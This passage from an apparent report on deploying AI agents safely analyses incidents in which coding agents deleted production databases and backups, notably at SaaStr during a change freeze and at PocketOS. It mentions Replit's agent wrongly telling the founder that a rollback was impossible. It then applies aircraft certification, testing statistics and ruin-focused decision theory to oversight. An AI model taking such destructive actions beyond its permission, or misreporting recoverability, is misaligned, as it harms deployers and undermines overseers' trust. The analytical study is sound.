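| Tier | Rule | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Auto | Act and log | 121 (68%) |
| T2 Notify | Act and tell the user, who can revoke the action | 9 (5%) |
| T3 Approve | Wait for a person's approval | 6 (3%) |
| T4 Forbid | Never act, or act only if several people authorise it | 41 (23%) |

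These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Bahidika based the tiers largely on harm that had already occurred, and put every incident with the most serious harm label in T4. A deployer has to choose the tier before a task like the one at PocketOS has harmed anyone. In 98 of the 177 incidents, the system had low autonomy, which in the paper means that a person approved each consequential action, so more than half of the sample provides little evidence about agents acting alone.

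Bahidika estimates that the top tier could have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 worst cases. The estimate treats the other 15 as T2, although the pilot's rubric puts them in T4. Bahidika acknowledges that the estimate assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out how much harmless work the ban would stop. Bahidika also notes that one person did the analysis, there was no separate sample to test the rubric on, and a single harm label covers events of very different sizes.

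### What makes a deletion permanent

Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions by coding agents. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a freeze on changes. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club, a data-science community, deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. In all three cases, the data survived in a place the agent could not reach.

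Two other cases are comparable, though neither is known to involve an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer gave the same delete command for the wrong production volume. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In October, Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an agent had wiped the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

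| Case | Deleted | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Production database | The platform's rollback function | Data restored |
| DataTalks.Club | Production database and snapshots | A snapshot held by Amazon's support staff | Data restored a day later |
| Railway customer, 13 April | Production volume | Nothing that staff offered | Permanent, according to staff |
| PocketOS | Production volume and its backups | Railway's own backups | Data restored within about two days |
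| *The Challenge Sverige* | Finished edit | Raw footage | New edit; premiere moved from November to 2027 |

Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up backups, so a copy of the volume in the first Railway case may well have existed too. PocketOS got its data back after a post with millions of views, but a deployer shouldn't count on that. On 24 April, the sensible classification for this command was "irreversible", because Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent. A deployer also can't rely on the agent's opinion about whether an action can be undone. Replit's agent wrongly told SaaStr's founder that a rollback was impossible.

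The television case is in between. The footage survived, so the loss was months of delay and the cost of editing the series again. A deleted database of car bookings can be rebuilt only from whatever traces remain in payment records and emails.

Kaya and colleagues also measured how much built-in recovery features reduce permanent data loss. They ran 432 trials with broad permissions on each of nine databases. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed protected rows in 59 trials, and the database had no default way to restore them. On Cassandra, agents did so in 62 trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers recovered the rows every time. ClickHouse lets users undo a dropped table for eight minutes, which reduced the number of trials with permanent loss from 68 to 17. However, the researchers attempted recovery within seconds, and a user who noticed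 the loss after eight minutes could not have used the undo. Across all the databases, agents destroyed only a backup copy of a table in more than half of the trials with permanent loss.

Railway's new 48-hour delay has the same problem, though less severely. Staff notice within minutes that a live database is gone, but could easily miss a deleted archive for two days. The delay therefore justifies a lower tier more for deleting a live database than for deleting an archive.

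Ordinary backups helped most. In a separate test without any AI, Kaya and colleagues ran 80 scripted mistakes on four databases. Without preparation, 68 of them caused permanent loss, but none did with the minimum backup that the suppliers recommend. The test favoured backups because each one was fresh and no new data had arrived since it was made, whereas PocketOS's backup was three months old.

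### Why incident lists cannot give a failure rate

A deployer can't estimate the likelihood of such incidents from a count alone, because nobody publishes how many times agents ran without incident. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents that caused real-world harm between January 2025 and October 2026, and 32 of them were data losses. The rate of data loss would be about 1 in 3 million if agents ran 100 million times without incident, and about 1 in 300 million if they ran 10 billion times. If only one loss in a hundred became public, both rates would be a hundred times higher. These guesses are all defensible, and the highest resulting rate is 10,000 times the lowest.

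Reporting is also selective. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while the customer who lost a volume to the same command eleven days earlier got one reply in a help forum. Wang and colleagues warn that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about. Incidents that met their criteria for replication rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, which could reflect less reliable agents, more agents or more press interest.

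The recorded severity of a listed incident may be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports and found that 76 needed correcting. Sources contradicted two, including the one about the television series. The PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database mentions the recovery, but the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, records "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. The August 2026 review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes what appears to be the same incident and states that the backups could not be recovered.

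Replications don't establish how often this harm occurs in real use either. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but the researchers had deliberately included the hazard in every session. In a matching setup without the hazard, harm occurred in at most 1% of sessions. The rate in real use depends on how often agents encounter such hazards, which varies by company.

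The lists are much more useful for answering the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what can go wrong. A deployer who reads about PocketOS can search its own files for forgotten tokens right away, even without knowing how often agents find such tokens.

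## Aircraft certification: severity classes and the limits of testing

Aircraft regulators start with severity and work back to a permitted failure rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has makers of large airplanes sort the possible failures of their systems into five classes, with a stricter limit for each more serious class. The limits appear in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also called Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, which describes one accepted way of complying with the regulation:

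| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million |
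| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure is one that nobody expects to happen in the entire service life of all airplanes of a given type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider this a reasonable requirement because an airplane has many critical systems.

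### A separate budget for each class

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. Later they divided this among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which left one per billion flight hours for each.

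A deployer could do the same calculation. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin per year, and its agent can perform 20 kinds of action that might cause ruin. Dividing that risk equally gives each kind a limit of 1 in 20,000 per year. If the agent performs each kind 10,000 times a year, that limit equals one failure in 200 million actions.

The limits apply to each severity class separately, so a manufacturer can't make up for a catastrophic risk by preventing smaller failures. Suppose a major failure costs $1 million and a catastrophic one costs $1 billion (the FAA doesn't assign dollar values). An airplane with one failure of each kind, both exactly at the limit, loses an average of $10 an hour from the first and $1 from the second. If a redesign halves the rate of the major failure but makes the catastrophic one five times as likely, the average total loss falls from $11 to $10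 an hour. The redesign is better by expected value, but it breaks the catastrophic limit.

The FAA also restricts averaging over time. If a failure can happen only during landing, for example, the manufacturer can't lower the calculated risk by including hours of safe cruising. This matters a lot for agents, because 10,000 successful actions may include 9,990 searches and only ten deletions, and only those ten should count when deciding whether to trust the agent with deletions.

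The limits alone are similar to an expected-value rule. Each of the last two is 100 times stricter than the one before, so if losses also grew 100-fold from each class to the next, the expected loss at the limit would be the same in all three. The ban on trading between classes and a separate rule about single failures make the system stricter than an expected-value rule.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

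Under the regulation, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for an exemption. Several failures count as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

PocketOS would have broken this rule, because one command destroyed both its database and its backups. The rule is probably the most useful part of the FAA's system for deployers, because they can apply it without estimating how often agents fail.

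A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. For such hidden failures, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup system that silently breaks about once in 1,000 days would need a daily check to meet this limit. The backup is then unavailable at most 0.1% of the time, so a failure that destroys the live system once in a million hours would coincide with a broken backup about once in a billion hours.

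The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of errors by pilots or maintenance staff. A manufacturer can count on pilots to respond to a failure only after verifying that the warning appears, that the pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Deployers could hold human approval steps to the same standard. A request to delete a volume wouldn't meet that standard if the approver saw only the volume's ID.

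### Software levels instead of failure rates

Engineers can often measure how reliable a physical part is by testing many copies until some wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes that are present from the start and show up only with certain inputs, not because it wears out. The FAA notes that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it accepts evidence about how developers built the system and asks for more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

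For software, it refers manufacturers to DO-178, an industry standard whose current version, DO-178C, has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, and each condition's own effect on the decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
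| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The objectives include tracing each requirement to code and tests, reviewing the design and controlling changes. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

None of these levels corresponds to a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard on methods that predict reliability from data about the development process: "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier version of the standard because, in their reading, it required a very low failure probability, stated that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted evidence too weak to demonstrate it.

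The FAA defends its combination of fail-safe design, numbers and engineering judgment on the grounds that it has kept system safety acceptable in service. That record is good evidence for the aviation system as a whole, which has decades of experience and often reuses proven designs. It is much weaker evidence that any particular set of development practices produces a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and AI agents have no comparable service record.

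### The rule of three

If a deployer has only a clean test record, a short calculation shows how much it proves. Suppose an agent has performed n actions without a failure, and each action had the same independent chance p of failing. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore:

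p ≈ 3/n

To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours this way, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 airplanes around the clock would shorten this to 34 years, but a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

For an agent whose failures cost $10 million each, the rule gives:

| Actions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected loss per action at that bound |
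|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | $300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | $30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | $1 |

After 10,000 clean actions, the expected loss could therefore still be $3,000 per action. The true figure may be far lower, but the record isn't long enough to establish that. An agent that fails once in 10 million actions would produce such a record 99.9% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would produce it 37% of the time. The second agent is 1,000 times as dangerous, but the first is only 2.7 times as likely to produce a clean record. Action B in the opening example had an expected loss of $1 per run. Confirming that would take 30 million clean runs, or 82 years at 1,000 runs a day.

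The rule also assumes that test conditions match real use, that the agent doesn't change and that someone notices every failure. A model update or a new tool breaks the second assumption, so strictly the count should start again. The third assumption is hard to meet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the logs record failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Likewise, when a reviewer blocks an agent's action, the deployer may never learn whether it would have done harm.

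### Two results from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long testing would take for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 units would take 114 years to produce a first failure. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

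Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make testing practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate after each repair and extended it to the target failure rate. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in real test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

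Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record predicts. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. To represent an assessor who knows very little, they treated all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. After n failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is then:

n / (n + t)

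When t equals n, this probability is one half. The same formula applies to an agent's actions. After 10,000 actions without a failure, an agent has a 91% chance of completing another 1,000 without one, a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 and a 1% chance of completing another million. So a deployer that tests an action for a month and then permits it for ten years relies mostly on something other than the test.

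The starting belief is pessimistic because it gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic. They therefore worked out what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had a 50% chance of running a million more without one. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

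### Prior knowledge and design evidence

Assessors usually know something about an airplane or an agent before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence helps, but they think it rarely helps enough. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that chance is 90%, far below the confidence that a catastrophic risk calls for. The calculation also assumes that the ninth product resembles the first eight, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways that nobody has measured.

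Evidence that a system has no relevant fault is much more powerful. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that good development practice supports a claim that no such fault exists, rather than a claim that failures occur at a particular low rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to combine such partial knowledge with a clean record. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with them.

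Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component can never fail in the relevant way, and has no idea how often it would fail if it can. After 10,000 clean runs, the formula gives at least a 97% chance of another 10,000 clean runs and about a 90% chance of another million. Without that initial confidence, the chances are 50% and 1%. Almost all of the long-run confidence comes from the initial 90%, so that number needs a strong justification. Related work also shows that the conclusions can change significantly if the runs are even slightly dependent on each other.

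This reasoning suits a small piece of ordinary software, such as a gate that blocks every command outside a short approved list. Engineers can read all of its code, test every rule and perhaps prove that it works as specified. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems with such checks in mind, for example by limiting the number of parts that interact.

It is much less convincing for the AI model itself. A single prompt runs almost every line of the program that computes a model's answer, so a test could satisfy DO-178C's statement-coverage rule and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour. That behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for each one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the traditional approach requires near-complete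 understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for AI.

A longer argument doesn't necessarily solve this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

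### Redundancy

Aircraft designers get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by using several of each. If three programs vote, each is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, then two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testers can estimate each program's rate from about a million runs, so they don't need to test a trillion.

However, Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can verify by testing that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs should fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about 1,000 times more frequent than calculated, but a 100-year test would still probably show none.

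The direct evidence against independence comes only from less reliable programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One of Littlewood and Strigini's explanations is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places.

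A second AI model that checks the first could have the same weakness, especially if the two had similar training. If each misses one bad action in 100, together they miss one in 10,000 when their errors are independent, and one in 100 when they miss the same ones. A gate made of ordinary software is more likely to fail for different reasons, although its author may have overlooked the same unusual case that confuses the model.

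### How much cheap testing helps agents

Agents have one advantage over aircraft, because a deployer can run many copies in simulation. If a simulated task takes five minutes, running 30 million of them would take 285 years on one copy but about ten days on 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli recognised a similar exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in normal use but that testers can run quickly. They calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for one with ten inputs a second.

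In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made very large tests feasible, but argued that the main doubts were now whether the test setup was trustworthy and whether it could detect a wrong result. For agents, these doubts seem to be a more serious limit than the number of runs. Thirty million clean runs would not have revealed what happened at PocketOS if the simulation had no stray production token. A later section covers forecasting rare failures from near-failures, which needs fewer runs but also depends on realistic tests.

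A deployer can also reduce how much it has to prove about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that assurance should aim for the safe use of AI within a larger system rather than for "safe AI". Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar idea in draft guidance from 1991 in the British nuclear industry. Plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safeguards.

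The agent's 10,000 clean actions are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, and a gate of that quality would let through one in 10,000 of those failures. The combined rate is at most 3 in 100 million, which reduces the largest expected loss per action from $3,000 to 30 cents. Testers could support the claim about the gate by showing that it blocks all of 30,000 dangerous commands. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the gate is no more likely to miss the agent's failures than the test commands. A gate that checked only for a tool named "delete" could pass all 30,000 tests and still let through the web request that deleted PocketOS's database.

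## Samuelson's bet and the risk of ruin

A deployer may hesitate to let an agent take a risky action once but permit it 100,000 times, expecting the gains to outweigh the losses over time. The economist Paul Samuelson criticised this kind of reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Over lunch, he had offered some colleagues a bet on one coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would take 100 such bets.

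### One toss or a hundred

Each toss gains $50 on average, so 100 tosses gain $5,000 on average. The colleague loses money overall only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. In about 95% of cases he ends up between $2,000 and $8,000 ahead.

Samuelson's argument against his colleague starts from the last toss. Suppose the colleague has made 99 tosses and can choose whether to make one more. He refuses single tosses, so he would rather stop, which means 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson concludes that someone who maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome) and refuses one toss must also refuse the series.

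This holds only if the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could take him to, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Samuelson adds in a footnote that a long series can be the best choice for someone who would accept single tosses when richer, as long as losses don't become unbearable when poorer. Ross (1999) also argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory.

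For example, suppose the colleague minds each dollar below his starting wealth four times as much as he enjoys each dollar above it. One toss is then worth half of $200 minus half of $400, or −$100 to him. Two tosses are worth −$50, and he did tell Samuelson he would refuse two. But 100 tosses are worth almost the full $5,000, because he hardly ever ends up behind. His choices are consistent, since he would accept a single toss once he was $100 ahead.

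So the colleague may have been right about his own bet. As Samuelson pointed out about insurance, a company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose, even though a loss becomes less likely. Dividing the same bets among more people, or making each bet smaller, reduces each person's risk. The colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1. His average gain would be $50, his chance of a net loss would still be 1 in 2,300, and he could lose at most $100. A deployer can similarly have an agent send a large payment in 100 parts, but this helps only if the errors are independent. If the agent has the wrong account number, all 100 parts go to the wrong place.

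Samuelson also rejects the rule of choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off. Under that rule, you would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule is even more dangerous for agents. If action B from the opening example earned one cent per run, it would leave the deployer better off in all but one of 10 million runs, but would lose an average of 99 cents per run.

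### When one loss ends play

The colleague can lose a toss and carry on. Now take a firm worth $10 million whose agent performs an action that gains $150 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the whole firm. The firm pays its profits out to its owners, so it always has $10 million to lose. The average loss per action is $100, which leaves an expected gain of $50. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of ruin is:

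1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Unlike the coin bet, which repetition made safer, this bet becomes more dangerous the more often it is repeated. The owners end up behind if the firm collapses before it has paid out $10 million, a total it reaches after about 66,700 actions. The chance that they end up behind is 1 in 100,000 if the agent acts once and about 49% if it acts 100,000 times.

The average result is still a gain of $3.2 million. This is less than $50 times 100,000, or $5 million, because a ruined firm stops earning. On average, the agent completes about 63,200 successful actions, which bring in $9.5 million, and the loss from ruin averages $6.3 million. An investor with a small stake in each of 1,000 such firms could reasonably accept these odds if the firms fail independently, because the investor would profit overall even though most of the firms would collapse. The odds are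 much worse for a founder who owns nothing else, and for the firm's staff and customers.

If the firm keeps its profits, it has more to lose after every success. Once it is worth $15 million, the average loss from another action equals the $150 gain. Reaching that point takes about 33,300 successful actions, and the firm has a 28% chance of collapsing first. Beyond it, even a deployer who cares only about the average outcome should stop, although the agent and the action are the same as before.

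### Kelly's rule and growth over time

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who reinvests his winnings. If he bets at even money and wins more than half the time, staking everything each round maximises his average wealth, but he will almost certainly go broke eventually. If he wins 60% of the time, his average wealth after ten rounds is 6.2 times what he started with, but his chance of having any money left is 0.6%.

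Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of his money. If q is the chance of winning and f is the fraction he stakes, that rate is:

G = q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f = 2q − 1, which is 20% in this example. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes this fraction will eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

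A favourite example in this literature is a coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth or removes 40%. The average gain is 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so, as *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains, any one player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. A player who stakes only a quarter of it each time, which is the fraction that Kelly's method gives, does much better:

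| $1,000 after 100 rounds | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $131,500 | $3,460 |
| Median | $5 | $1,860 |
| Chance of being ahead | 14% | 69% |

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains why there is a gap between the average and the median. Almost everyone ends up with very little, but a few players become so rich that they dominate the average. In this example, the luckiest 1 in 60,000 players account for more than half of the average.

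The physicist Ole Peters drew a much broader conclusion from such cases. A process is ergodic if the average over possible outcomes equals the average one player experiences over time, and the coin game is not ergodic. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters claimed that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Peters and Gell-Mann had already proposed an alternative in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which is to judge a gamble by the average growth of wealth over time, with no utility function. The decision-maker has to specify how wealth changes. When gains and losses add up, the method amounts to maximising expected money, and when they multiply, to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's gambler does.

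Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. It ranks probability distributions, including those for one-off choices, so it doesn't need averages over time. This seems right. The coin is a problem for people who maximise expected money, but expected utility theory also allows people to value wealth by its logarithm, and anyone who does would refuse to stake everything on the coin.

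They also give a counterexample to choosing by growth rate. A person starts with $10,000 and picks one of two processes, each lasting three rounds:

- Process 1 divides wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain.
- Process 2 multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except that each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000.

Process 1 leaves a thousandth of a cent, while Process 2 has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving $10 million. Yet Process 1 has the higher average growth rate, because it loses three powers of ten per round and Process 2 loses an average of 19. The growth rate gives enormous weight to the difference between a thousandth of a cent and an even smaller amount, a difference nobody cares about.

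The same feature causes trouble for the firm, because losing everything means taking the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A firm that follows Kelly's rule must therefore refuse every action with any chance of total loss, even 1 in a trillion, and no business could operate like that. The rule is more useful if the firm can limit the damage. With $10 million and profits reinvested, it would accept the same $150 gain and the same 1 in 100,000 chance of failure if a failure cost at most about $7.7 million. A backup that the agent can't reach might keep the loss below that limit.

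Kelly said that his rule applies only if the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amount at risk. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should maximise his expected gain instead. Many agent actions are closer to that weekly bet, because each one, such as sending a customer email, risks only a small share of the deployer's money. Kelly's rule matters more where losses compound or where one failure could take a large share of that money.

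### Putting a price on ruin

Expected utility theory can handle the firm's problem if the deployer counts the whole cost of ruin. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin. To be consistent with the theory, this investor must choose the option with the highest value of:

expected wealth − k × chance of ruin

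Here k is a fixed extra cost of ruin, beyond the money lost. Suppose the firm's collapse would also cost its staff and customers $8 million, and the firm counts that cost. The average loss per action is then $18 million divided by 100,000, or $180. This is more than the $150 gain, so the firm should refuse. It should also refuse at any other extra cost above $5 million.

With a price, the deployer can also work out how much a safeguard is worth. Removing the risk is worth $180 per action, and halving it is worth $90. If a safeguard halves the risk and costs $20, the firm nets $150 − $90 − $20 = $40 and can allow the action.

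The weak point is the probability. If the true chance of ruin is 1 in a million, the average loss is only $18 and the firm is giving up a good opportunity. By the rule of three, the firm would need 300,000 clean actions to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 1 in 100,000. If the chance really is 1 in 100,000, running that test on the live business would ruin the firm with a probability of 95%. It has to test in a simulation or rely on other evidence. The price is also partly a judgment, and a very high price would rule out almost everything. (Martin Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe, the subject of the next section, concerns expected losses that are infinite.)

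### Buchak's extra weight on bad outcomes

Expected utility theory lets people be cautious about money but not about utility itself. Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that allows both. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The value of a gamble is then:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

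The function u measures how good each outcome is, and r measures how much the person cares about benefits they may not get. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit with an 80% chance counts for only 64% of its value.

Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job, worth 4 units of utility, and a risky start-up. The start-up gives at least 1 unit, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of a final 1. Its expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. With r(p) = p², which squares each probability, the start-up is worth 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or about 3.10, and the person should take the stable job.

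The theory matches all three answers Samuelson's colleague gave if utility equals money and r(p) = p². One toss is then worth −$25, two are worth −$12.50 and 100 are worth about $4,150. With this function, a gamble's value is the average outcome of the worse of two independent plays.

That also shows why it adds little protection against very rare disasters. If a disaster has probability p, its weight is:

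1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

When p is small, this is almost 2p, since two plays give a rare disaster twice as many chances to happen. The firm's 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin counts as nearly 2 in 100,000, and the average loss rises from $100 to nearly $200. The firm would refuse the action for a gain of $150 but accept it for $201. A tenfold error in the probability matters far more than this doubling.

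A steeper function doesn't solve the problem. With r(p) = p^100, a rare disaster gets about 100 times its normal weight, but the person would also value a 99% chance of $100 at only $37. A function with a sudden drop just below certainty could give every possible disaster a weight of at least 0.1%, but a 1 in 100,000 chance would then get almost the same weight as a 1 in a trillion chance.

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. This is awkward for a deployer, who may want to be relaxed about calendar entries and very cautious about the survival of the company. The paper also criticises Buchak's theory for violating betweenness, the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind deciding between them by coin toss.

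### Safety first and its threshold

A. D. Roy took a different approach in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952). Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe it as minimising the probability of disaster while keeping expected wealth at or above the disaster level. If the firm followed this principle literally, it would not use the agent at all. In a more practical version, which Arzac analyses, an investor maximises expected wealth while keeping the chance of ruin below a fixed limit.

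If the firm limits its chance of ruin to 1 in 1,000 a year, it could run its action about 100 times a year. Managers can easily explain and check such a limit, and they don't have to put a dollar value on the firm's collapse. They still need to know the chance of ruin per action.

Arzac's main objection is that no particular limit is right in advance. Under a fixed limit, the 101st action is forbidden whether it would earn $150 or $150 million, which conflicts with expected utility theory. A limit can also select a poor compromise. One of Arzac's examples has three portfolios:

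| Portfolio | Chance of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 0.89 |
| Middle | 55% | 0.97 |
| Bold | 75% | 1.12 |

An investor who limits the chance of ruin to 55% picks the middle portfolio. But tossing a coin to choose between the cautious and bold portfolios would give the same 55% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of about 1.00. No fixed penalty for ruin would make the middle portfolio the best choice.

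A deployer can also evade the limit by splitting a risk. If each project may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the firm, managers can divide 100,000 actions into 1,000 projects of 100 actions. Every project meets the limit, but together they can give the firm a 63% chance of ruin. The firm can prevent this by setting one limit for all its projects and dividing it among them, as British regulators did for Concorde's systems. It must still choose what period the limit covers, because a 1 in 1,000 chance each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years. Splitting doesn't evade a price on risk, because 1,000 small projects together face the same charge as one large one.

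The rules can be compared by applying them to the firm's action at two different probabilities of ruin:

| Rule | Ruin 1 in 100,000 | Ruin 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | Allow | Allow |
| Ruin priced at $18 million | Refuse | Allow |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | Refuse | Allow |
| Kelly's growth rate | Refuse | Refuse |
| Limit of 1 in 1,000 a year | Allow about 100 a year | Allow about 1 million a year |

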